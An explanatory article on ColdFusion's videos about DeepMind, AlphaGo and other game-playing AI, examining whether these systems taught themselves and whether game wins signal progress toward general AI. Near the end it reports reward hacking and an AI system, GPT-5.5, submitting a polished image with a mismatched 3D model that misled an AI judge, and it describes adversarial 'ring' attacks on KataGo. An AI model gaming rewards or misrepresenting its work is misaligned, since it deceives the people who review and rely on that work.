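# Dagogo Altraide's ColdFusion videos on DeepMind, AlphaGo and game-playing AI

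## What did ColdFusion tell its viewers about DeepMind and AlphaGo?

ColdFusion is a YouTube documentary channel about technology, science and business. Dagogo Altraide, who lives in Perth, Australia, founded it and narrates its videos. He started in 2007, aged 17, with phone reviews and app guides, according to YesPress' *Dagogo Altraide*, an unsigned and rather admiring profile. He took a degree in mechanical engineering in 2012 and moved the channel towards longer documentaries around 2014. The profile lists 5.2 million subscribers and 550 million views in 2026. Tubefilter's *YouTube Millionaires* (2017), an interview with him, reported about 1.3 million subscribers in October 2017, the year after AlphaGo's most famous match.

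Altraide's stated aim, reproduced in TheTVDB's *ColdFusion* (2020), is to let viewers "experience the cutting edge of the world around us in a relaxed atmosphere". According to his author biography, *Dagogo Altraide*, teachers have shown the videos in classrooms and lecture halls. When Tubefilter asked how he makes technical ideas sound simple, he said he takes in the information, asks himself "what are they ACTUALLY saying?", and then interprets the jargon or finds an analogy. He kept every scene under about five seconds and wanted a viewer with the sound off to have a rough idea of the subject. He spent about three days researching a news video and up to two weeks on a bigger project. The only detailed account of a new AI system available as quickly as three days is usually the one its makers have published, so it helps to know what DeepMind was saying about itself at the time.

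### DeepMind, Go and the match in Seoul

DeepMind is an AI laboratory founded in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and later merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups. Google DeepMind's account of its history says the original aim was to build general AI systems. The end goal of that work is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who led the lab, said in a lecture recorded by the University of Oxford (2016) that February that the first step was to "solve intelligence" and the second was to use it to solve everything else. He granted that the second step might sound fantastical, but said that in practice the lab was trying to build general-purpose learning algorithms.

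The lab used games to test such algorithms quickly. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used each of the following techniques. A neural network is a program with many numbers that training adjusts, using examples or experience, until the outputs are useful. Supervised learning trains a system to reproduce given answers, such as the moves of expert players. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, such as a game score. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, a program improves by playing against copies of itself. Tree search means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move.

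Go is an old Chinese board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but computers took much longer to beat the best Go players. One reason is that Go games are longer, with as many as 200 turns compared with about 40 in chess, according to Fortune (2016). Another, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, is that the concepts strong players use are much harder to turn into an algorithm than the rules are. The article adds that no program before AlphaGo had beaten a professional under regular tournament conditions. Forecasters had expected such a win to be at least a decade away.

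In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion 5-0 in private, and DeepMind announced the result in the journal *Nature* the following January. In March 2016 AlphaGo played a public match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, whom Google described as the top player of the past decade, and won four of the five games. SiliconANGLE's *Google's AlphaGo AI wins astounding 4-1 victory against Lee Sedol* (2016) quoted Hassabis as telling reporters he was "kind of speechless", and noted that the lost game showed the program could be beaten.

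### The DeepMind video

Altraide introduced the subject in a video titled "Google's Deep Mind Explained! - Self Learning A.I." Transcripts of this video and the two discussed after it were not available, so this account relies on their titles, their descriptions and Altraide's own writing, which together offer very little about the DeepMind video. The start of its description, as reproduced in Monrovia's *Google S Deep Mind Explained*, consists of a subscription link, a link to Altraide's page on the crowdfunding site Patreon, and the label "Visual animal AI", which looks like a pointer to source material. The video was online by about 2018, when a viewer wrote about it on the blogging site Steemit.

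The claim in the video's title, "Self Learning A.I.", is close to what DeepMind was already saying in its own publicity. In January 2016 the company announced that the most significant thing about AlphaGo was its use of general machine learning techniques, instead of hand-crafted rules, to "figure out for itself how to win at Go" (Google's *AlphaGo*). A parallel announcement, Google Research's *AlphaGo*, describes the program as improving itself "just by watching and playing games".

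The phrase can be read in three quite different ways. The weakest reading is that nobody wrote the strategy by hand and the program acquired it through training. DeepMind claimed this in its announcements, and it was true. A stronger reading is that the program learned without any human examples. The word "watching" in the Google Research version is evidence against this for the AlphaGo of 2016, because the program watched human play. The strongest reading is that the system keeps improving on its own, in any field, with no engineers involved. Nothing in either announcement supports this, but a newcomer could easily read it that way, and some of the press coverage encouraged it. SiliconANGLE wrote that AlphaGo improves its skills as it gains more data, which makes a program that engineers trained for one game sound like something that improves by itself.

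At least one viewer came away alarmed. The Steemit post *Google's Deep Mind Explained!* describes a system that "can learn anything" and keeps upgrading itself. Its writer invites readers to "see and be scared" at an AI that aims its shots in a game by predicting where its opponent will be, and urges people to band together before an exponential take-off. The only reply reads, in part, "AI will prevail". The post shows how far a viewer's conclusions could go after a video with "self learning" in its title. But it is one person's reaction, and it would be unfair to attribute any of it to Altraide, who may have said the opposite.

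### The Dota 2 and AutoML videos

A second video concerns OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory backed by Elon Musk. On 11 August 2017, its program beat the professional Danylo "Dendi" Ishutin at Dota 2, a fantasy battle game, in two consecutive demonstration matches at the game's annual championship. Morris (2017), in *This Elon Musk-Backed Startup Just Used AI to Defeat a Pro Gamer*, reported the result the next day. The video "Elon Musk's Artificial Intelligence Destroys Champion Gamer!" is often taken for ColdFusion's account of the event, but SupplyChainToday's page of the same title presents it without naming a maker. The site also links to a page whose title nearly matches that of a 2022 ColdFusion video, which makes the attribution plausible but is weak evidence that the video's words are Altraide's.

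Whoever made it, the title gets the result right but omits the terms of the contest. Dota 2 is normally played by two teams of five, but this match was one player against one program. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Upcomer's *Elon Musk's OpenAI bot beats top Dota 2 players*, stated the one-on-one format and said that the bot had learned from scratch by self-play, without imitating human players or using tree search. "Self learning" therefore fits this bot better than it fits the AlphaGo that beat Lee. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI as a Dota 2 bot* was less enthusiastic about the win and argued that several conditions of the match had heavily favoured the bot.

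The third video, "AI Codes its Own 'AI Child' - Artificial Intelligence breakthrough!", is certainly ColdFusion's. It came out on 15 January 2018 and runs for six minutes. It covers AutoML, a Google Brain project to automate part of the design of neural networks. The description, in TheTVDB's *AI Codes its Own 'AI Child'* (2020), calls AutoML "one of the first successful automated AI projects". Net Literacy, a non-profit that catalogues teaching material on AI, recorded more than 1.1 million views for the video.

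The "child" in the title is engineers' jargon for a neural network designed by another network. In AutoML, a network called the controller proposes a design for the child model. The software builds the child, trains it on a task such as recognising objects in photographs, and measures how well it does. The controller receives that score as a reward and uses it to propose a better design. The loop repeats many times, so this is reinforcement learning again, with network designs in place of moves in a game.

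Net Literacy's one-sentence summary of the video treats two different accounts of this process as the same. The first is that Google's system "has learned how to replicate itself". The second is that a controller network can create a child architecture, which can then be trained on a particular task. The second is right, but the first is wrong if taken literally. The controller designs a different network for a different job, and a child that sorts photographs cannot design further networks. People also chose the task, the building blocks and the measure of success. It is unclear whether Altraide or the cataloguer wrote the line about replication, but the phrase "codes its own AI child" in Altraide's title is closer to the first account.

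### Altraide's book and his forecasts

No known ColdFusion video covers DeepMind's later game-playing and scientific systems. The Reflex's *coldfusion*, a repost site's list of the channel's videos from about 2022 to 2025, has many titles on AI, most about chatbots and the companies behind them. None of the titles mentions AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo), the strategy game StarCraft, or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This is weak evidence that the channel didn't cover them, because AlphaGo Zero and DeepMind's StarCraft program made news before the list begins.

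Altraide's book gives a better sense of how he explains things, since the words there are certainly his. He published *New Thinking* in 2018. Its subtitle gives the range as "from Einstein to Artificial Intelligence", but the book starts earlier, with the industrial revolution, which Altraide, in *Cold Fusion Presents*, calls "the single biggest change for mankind in history". His explanation of the steam engine is clear and quick, and he describes each practical problem before naming the person whose invention addressed it. Rain flooded the mines, and men carried the water out in buckets. Thomas Newcomen built a pump that used the expansion of steam, but it burned too much coal. James Watt then added a separate chamber, which cut fuel use by 75 percent. Altraide then moves on to factories and locomotives.

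The larger thesis of Altraide's book, according to its blurb, is that each stage of technology builds on the last, so that advances "begin to increase at an exponential rate". The frightened viewer on Steemit also wrote of something exponential, but had in mind a single machine that upgrades itself, not people building on each other's work throughout the history of invention.

Altraide's own forecasts from the period were much more modest than that. When Tubefilter asked him in the October 2017 interview where technology was heading over the next few years, he listed consumer products, and his list did not include general AI. He named personal A.I. helpers, phones as capable as the PCs of the day, virtual and augmented reality glasses as light as sunglasses, and better batteries. He considered batteries the most important and thought demand from electric cars would improve them.

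## Did these systems teach themselves to beat human experts?

AI researchers also use the phrase "self-learning", but in a narrower sense than a newcomer might guess. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, calls a Go program from his doctoral work "a principled self-learning system". The program played against itself and learned by trial and error which patterns of stones tended to lead to a win. Silver still wrote the learning method and defined what counted as winning. By this standard, a system taught itself if its skill came from its own play and not from examples of good human play. Whether it surpassed experts is a separate question that depends a good deal on which experts it played and under what conditions.

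### The Atari program

DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, played games for the Atari 2600, an early home video game console. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) lists the program's inputs as the pixels on the screen, the available actions and the score. Nobody programmed in the fact that balls bounce or specified which action moved the paddle left.

DQN's neural network takes in a few recent frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs one number for each available action. The number, written Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and playing well afterwards. The program usually takes the action with the highest number and occasionally a random one, so that it keeps trying new things. At the start of training the numbers are meaningless. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, corrects them a little at a time:

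Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the program has just received, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better one, which includes a reward the program actually got. For example, if the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, γ = 0.9 and the best next value is 3, the better estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. With α = 0.1, the old estimate then rises from 2 to 2.17. Over millions of frames, points scored late in a game gradually raise the estimates for the earlier actions that led to them.

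There are too many possible screens to store a number for each, so DQN adjusts the network's weights to shrink the square of that gap. This kind of training is often unstable. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, the 2015 paper by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues that describes DQN in full, presents two ways to steady it. The network trains on random samples of stored experience, because consecutive frames are nearly identical, and an older copy of the network, updated only periodically, calculates the better estimate.

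They then ran the same method, with the same settings, on 49 games. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them. The researchers also compared it with a professional games tester, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the tester scores 100. DQN reached 75 or more on 29 games. It did best on Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the brick wall, so that the ball bounced around behind the wall and knocked out bricks there.

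The lowest-ranked games were Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Gravitar. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to make a long run of correct moves before the score changes. Random actions almost never get that far, so r stays at zero and the update has no reward to pass back to earlier actions. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that such games, which need longer-range planning, were still a major challenge for all existing systems.

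"Taught itself" is accurate for DQN, which was trained without any human play. The researchers chose its settings through an informal search on five of the games, but that did not show it how to play. However, the same method was used to train a separate network for each of the 49 games, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well. "Surpassed experts" is much less well supported. The human benchmark was a professional tester, not a record holder, and "human-level" meant three quarters of the tester's score. DQN scored below that on 20 games.

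### How AlphaGo learned Go

AlphaGo first learned from human games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe a training set of about 29 million positions from 160,000 games by strong players on an online Go server. They used these positions to train a policy network, which takes in a board position and gives a probability for every legal move. Training raised the probability of the move the human had played. After about three weeks on 50 graphics processors, the network's top choice matched the human's in 57% of positions it had not seen before, compared with a previous best of 44%. Google also mentioned the human moves in its announcement, a few paragraphs before the line about AlphaGo working out Go for itself.

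In the next stage, self-play, a copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. It received a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the game ended. Training made the moves from won games more probable and the moves from lost games less so. This took a day and about 1.3 million games. The improved copy beat the original network, which was trained by imitation, more than 80% of the time. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

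The researchers also needed a value network, which estimates who is going to win from a given position. They first trained it on the human games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. Its error was about twice as large on new positions as on the ones it had trained on (0.37 against 0.19). They fixed this by generating about 30 million games of self-play and taking a single position from each, which made the two errors nearly equal (0.234 against 0.226).

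### How AlphaGo chose a move

During a game AlphaGo combined these networks in a tree search. It ran a large number of simulations from the current position. Each one followed a path of moves and replies until it reached a position at the edge of the tree, evaluated that position and passed the result back up the path. The evaluation was an average of the value network's estimate and the outcome of a rollout, a very fast and fairly crude playing-out of the rest of the game. At each step along the path, the simulation followed the move with the highest value of

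Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the probability that the policy network gave the move before any search. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that chose this move, and c is a constant that sets how much weight exploration gets. The term after the plus sign is a bonus that favors moves with a high P that few simulations have tried. It shrinks as n grows, so Q counts for more.

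The following example is invented. Let c = 1 and N = 100, with two candidate moves:

| Move | P | Q | n | Q + cP√N / (1 + n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 60 | 0.40 + 5/61 ≈ 0.48 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.55 | 40 | 0.55 + 0.2/41 ≈ 0.55 |

The next simulation explores B, even though experts would play it only about one time in fifty. That does not yet make B the move on the board. AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a count is less sensitive to outliers than an average, and A still leads by 60 to 40. But if the averages hold, the next 21 simulations all go to B, which then leads by 61 to 60. (In its October 2015 match against the European champion, Fan Hui, AlphaGo used c = 5, which is kinder to moves that experts like. With the same P and Q, B would need a total of about a thousand simulations to overtake.)

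AlphaGo could depart from the human moves it had learned from, but a policy network trained on those moves still guided its search at every move of every game. Silver and colleagues found that this network worked better for supplying P than the stronger version trained by self-play, presumably because people consider a varied range of promising moves, while self-play had trained the stronger network to find the single best one. The self-play network contributed indirectly, by generating the games that trained the value network.

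But imitation alone would not have beaten a professional. The imitating network without any search was rated 1,517 on the Elo scale, and the full program on one machine was rated 2,890. A gap of 230 points means the stronger side wins about 79% of games.

### Moves 37 and 78

The version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol in March 2016 was similar but stronger. According to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), it had larger networks, and its value network learned from games that the full program, including its search, had played against itself.

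The match log in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) records that AlphaGo made several creative moves in game two that surprised the expert commentators. The most famous, move 37, is a more extreme case of move B. A statement by AlphaGo's makers after the match, reproduced by History of Information, put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. With a P that small, the exploration bonus is close to nothing, so the move could collect visits only by having a high Q, which means the simulations that tried it kept reaching positions that AlphaGo evaluated as good.

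*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, a post on a personal blog, argues that AlphaGo must have learned the value of the move in self-play, and that another training run might never have explored such moves. This is mostly persuasive, since the value network did learn from self-play. But "must" is a little strong, because AlphaGo also searched ahead from the actual position during the match and averaged rollout results into its evaluations. AlphaGo did not get the move by copying experts, and the move is the best evidence from the match that the program had gone beyond its human examples. Lee said in a remark published by Google DeepMind that he had thought AlphaGo was "merely a machine" until one of its moves changed his mind.

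Lee's move 78 in game four also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, by the same estimate, and it led to his only win. The search rule may explain why such a move is dangerous to AlphaGo. The program uses the policy network to predict its opponent's replies as well as to pick its own moves, so a reply with a tiny P gets very few simulations. AlphaGo can therefore overrate a position because it has barely examined the strongest reply. This is an inference from the search rule, and the actual cause of the loss may have been more complicated.

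"Taught itself" is about half right for this AlphaGo. It improved greatly through self-play, but it started from what it had learned from human games, and a network trained on human games guided its search. "Surpassed experts" is accurate. Five games against one man is a small sample, and Fan Hui had won two of five informal games at faster time limits in October 2015. But a later version, AlphaGo Master, beat the strongest professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, which leaves little doubt.

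### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in the 2017 paper, used no human games. A single network gives both the move probabilities, p, and an estimate of the winner, v. It starts with random weights, so its first games are nonsense. In each position the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and chooses its move according to the visit counts. Because the search has looked ahead, its choices are usually much better than the network's first guesses. Training therefore uses the search as the teacher and adjusts the network to reduce

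(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the actual winner of the game and π is the set of probabilities that the search gave to each move. The first part pulls the network's prediction towards the real result, and the second pulls its guesses towards the search's choices. The better network then makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better choices to learn from, and so on.

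After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. It ran on one machine with four of Google's AI chips, while the older program used 48. During training it rediscovered many standard corner sequences and came to play some previously unknown ones more often. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

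The 100–0 score somewhat overstates what dropping the human games achieved, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. When Silver and colleagues tested the design separately, each of its two main changes was worth about 600 Elo points. For a fairer comparison, they also trained a network of the same new design to predict human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first day. AlphaGo Master also had the new design and learned through self-play, but it started from human games and used some handcrafted features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. So human examples were unnecessary and possibly a hindrance.

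People still supplied quite a lot. The paper lists the knowledge of Go that went in:

- the complete rules, which the search used to work out the position after any sequence of moves
- a scoring method
- a network shaped to fit the 19-by-19 grid
- the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing

The researchers also borrowed the network's general design from image recognition and used an automatic optimiser to set the search's parameters. None of this gave the program information about which moves are good. "Taught itself" is accurate for AlphaGo Zero if it means learning to play a game well after people had programmed in the rules. "Surpassed experts" is also accurate, although the evidence is indirect. AlphaGo Zero beat the programs that had beaten the best humans.

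### The Dota 2 bot and AutoML

OpenAI's Dota 2 bot, like AlphaGo Zero, learned by self-play alone. GeekWire (2017) reported that Danylo Ishutin lost the first match badly, forfeited the second and refused to play a third. OpenAI said the bot had also gone undefeated that week against many top professionals, including the player OpenAI considered the best in the world at one-on-one.

"Taught itself" is therefore fair, and so is "surpassed experts", if the claim is limited to that week and that format. The narrow format removed the teamwork of a normal match, made both sides use the same character out of the dozens available, and restricted which items they could buy. Other players soon defeated the bot, some with odd tactics that seem not to have come up in its training. Self-play is prone to this weakness because a program that practises only against copies of itself trains only on the situations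 those copies create.

AutoML designed neural networks rather than playing games. Its controller network taught itself in the limited sense that it learned from the scores of the child networks it proposed, without being shown good designs. The child networks did not teach themselves, because they learned to recognise objects from photographs that people had labelled. The controller could only combine standard components that experts had invented, such as image filters of different sizes, according to set rules. It could not add new components or change how the child networks trained. Google reported in 2017 that one of the resulting networks was slightly more accurate on a standard image test than the best published networks designed by people.

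## Were wins at games a sign of progress towards general AI?

DeepMind argued that AlphaGo mattered outside Go because of how it had learned. In the January 2016 announcement published by Google, David Silver and Demis Hassabis wrote that their methods were general purpose, and that they hoped one day to extend them to problems "from climate modelling to complex disease analysis". Hassabis explained the argument further in his Oxford lecture the following month. Programmers had written Deep Blue's knowledge of chess by hand, so it couldn't even play noughts and crosses unless they reprogrammed it from scratch. But AlphaGo's neural networks, reinforcement learning and tree search are not specific to Go. If they could master a game that programmers had struggled with for decades, it was reasonable to expect that they could learn many other things.

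This is a good argument that the method was general, but it doesn't show that the trained program was. AlphaGo couldn't play noughts and crosses either. DeepMind would have had to train new networks for that, which is easier than writing a new program by hand, but the Go networks would have been no help. Whether a system is AGI depends on what it can do once trained, so a general method counts as progress towards AGI only if people can eventually use it to train a general system.

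Hassabis also argued that reinforcement learning, if researchers could make it work perfectly, would be enough for human-level intelligence, because animals' brains use it. Experiments on monkeys in the 1990s had found that dopamine neurons behave much like one of its algorithms. But this doesn't show that reinforcement learning is enough, because brains also have a great deal of evolved structure, and people learn a lot from explanations and from watching each other. Later in the lecture, Hassabis made the weaker and more plausible claim that reinforcement learning is a vital component, alongside memory and other advances. He still thought human-level AI was "decades away".

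### AlphaZero and MuZero

The most direct test of the method was to try it on other games. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues described AlphaZero, which learns in nearly the same way as AlphaGo Zero. They gave it the rules of each game but no examples of human play. It overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training, and Elmo, a leading program for shogi (Japanese chess), after two hours. In Go, it took 30 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. These times are a little misleading, because thousands of Google's AI chips were generating games at once.

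AlphaGo Zero used the symmetry of the Go board, which chess and shogi lack. Their pieces also move in different ways, and many chess games end in draws. AlphaZero's success at both games is therefore strong evidence that the method didn't depend on features specific to Go. But AlphaZero still needed the rules of each game to look ahead, and most real problems don't have such exact rules.

MuZero, which DeepMind described in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020), had to learn the effects of its moves for itself. One network turns the current position into a list of numbers, the internal state. A second takes that state and a possible move, and predicts the next state and any reward. A third estimates which moves are promising and how well the game is likely to turn out. The tree search then looks ahead through these predicted states instead of real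 positions. Training adjusts all three networks so that their predictions match the rewards MuZero received, the results of its games and the choices of its search, but it doesn't require the internal state to resemble a board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record for average performance across 57 Atari games. "No rules supplied" is nearly accurate, though the game software still determined which moves were legal in the current position and who had won. MuZero also had to play an enormous number of games.

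Both programs support the claim about the method, at least within games, but they provide very little evidence for the claim about the trained program. A good human chess player would have a head start in learning shogi, but AlphaZero had none, because DeepMind trained a separate version for each of chess, shogi and Go, starting from random weights each time.

### Chatbots at chess

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, are roughly the opposite of specialized game-playing systems. They first learn by predicting human text, and a single trained model can translate a contract and attempt a game of chess.

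In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, held a knockout chess tournament for eight general-purpose models. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The standard of play was low. A model forfeited a game if it failed four times in a row to produce a legal move, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, went out in the first round because it repeatedly forfeited this way. The contest is more than a year old, so it is poor evidence of how well current chatbots play. But the AI systems with the broadest abilities in 2025 had learned them mainly from human writing, and they were weak at the games where DeepMind's methods had done best.

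### Rewards that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning has since become an important part of training language models. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which began as an ordinary language model and then learned by trial and error on problems where a program could check the final answer. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71%. The AlphaGo that beat Lee learned in the same order, first by imitating people and then by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero started without human examples, so its training was less like that of today's general systems.

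DeepMind's AlphaProof is more closely related to the game programs. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's algorithm and tries to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean determines which steps are legal and when a proof is complete, as the rules of Go do for moves and games. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. A year later several AI models solved five of six, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Olympiad problems have known answers, so doing well at them did not guarantee success in research, according to the same article.

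In July 2026 Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model from the AI company Anthropic, disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. An Anthropic employee used the model to find the disproof while watching the World Cup, according to IBM's *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play*.

The conjecture is about functions that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only polynomials. A function's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. The conjecture states that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial function can undo the first. A counterexample meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place, so no function can undo it. Mathematicians had failed to find one for 87 years. Checking a counterexample takes a fairly short calculation,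 and Fortune's *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026) reported that mathematicians quickly verified this one.

This is much closer to what DeepMind hoped for in 2016 than another win at a board game would be. It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to reinforcement learning and how much to the human mathematics in the model's training data. But the results can resemble AlphaGo's best moves. Nature reported that the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman compared another AI result of 2026 to a chess opening that nobody had thought of because of "human aesthetics and convention".

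In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argue that human text is running short as a source of progress and cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. They think future systems should therefore learn mostly from the results of their own actions. The rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels, and user feedback would help determine which measurements matter. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated roughly 100 million more.

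Silver and Sutton also concede that the game-playing systems never progressed from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones, which is significant because Silver was the lead researcher on AlphaGo. Their proposal to use measurements such as carbon dioxide levels as rewards is interesting, but such a measurement captures much less of what people want than a win does in Go.

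### What games have and most problems lack

Hassabis said in his lecture that games are practical for research because a lab can generate as much training data as it likes, run thousands of copies of a program at once, and measure progress by the score. These same advantages are reasons why success at games might not carry over to other problems. AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games, but a company can't launch a product millions of times to learn what works best.

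The exact score may be the hardest of these advantages to replace. A Go program is rewarded for winning, which is what its makers want. Outside games, the reward is usually only a stand-in for what the makers want, and systems find unintended ways to obtain it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases of inventive AI behaviour, credits reinforcement learning with real discoveries in Go and chess, but adds that the same creativity can produce solutions that "satisfy the letter of a reward definition while violating its spirit".

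The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects. Each system gets a client's brief, for example to redesign a ring or animate an advertisement, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. When the index came out, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

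The researchers also tried an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted 6.25%. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, alongside a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch. If a developer used an AI judge like this to supply rewards, training would presumably produce more misleading submissions of this kind.

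AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, did extremely well in a blind test in 2020, and DeepMind has released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. This success doesn't prove that the game methods carried over to science, because AlphaFold learned by supervised learning rather than self-play. Its training examples were structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over about fifty years and collected in a public database. One stage of training looks slightly like self-improvement. DeepMind had an early version, trained on the laboratory results, predict the shapes of about 350,000 more proteins, then used the confident predictions as extra training examples.

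Self-play would have been hard to use here because proteins have no opponent and there is no easy way to check a guess. In his slides, the DeepMind researcher Michael Figurnov gives two reasons why simulating the physics couldn't solve this problem. A computer would have to simulate far too many tiny steps one after another, and the protein's surroundings are often not fully specified. AlphaFold is good evidence that neural networks can solve a hard scientific problem when people have already gathered the right data, but it gives little reason to think that learning without such data works outside games.

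### How to beat a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a program that beats every professional must at least understand Go. They used KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network without limit but had no access to its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo at full strength and learn very little, so the researchers started it against weak early versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

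The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked that tactic and trained again. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but with ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

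The adversary itself plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but people can use the trick without a computer. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. This stopped the original adversary but not new ones, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One of their adversaries won 56% of games against a version of KataGo from May 2024, even with KataGo using 65,536 simulations per move. They also alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power then won 81% of games at a lower search setting. Ring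 attacks also worked when they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a quite different one. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, which would make it the same one that odd tactics seem to have exposed in OpenAI's Dota 2 bot.

These results cast doubt on the 2016 argument. Hassabis had told his Oxford audience that a general system "can deal gracefully with the unexpected", while narrow ones fail catastrophically. KataGo learned Go without hand-written strategy, yet it still failed at Go in the way he associated with narrow systems. Amateurs can learn to defend against the ring after a short explanation.

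The attack was unusually demanding, though, because KataGo couldn't learn between games while the adversary had practically unlimited practice against it. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be especially vulnerable. Superhuman results at a game can come with surprisingly patchy knowledge of it, but that doesn't rule out a more general system that combines the same methods with others.

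### AGI forecasts in late 2026

Hassabis now expects AGI much sooner than he did in the Oxford lecture. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that he expected it within two to three years. If "decades" in 2016 meant at least two, his predicted date is now at least seven years earlier. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him, gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg's term means roughly an AI agent that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can do, which is a lower bar than Hassabis's.

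Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and they expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly it has effects. The disagreement is partly about whether the success of trial and error in mathematics and programming will extend to work that nobody can score automatically.

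The Remote Labor Index offers some support to each side. Fable 5 could settle a famous mathematical problem while failing more than four in five freelance projects, a very large gap. But a rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months makes it hard to argue that AI isn't improving at open-ended work.

### Altraide's later videos

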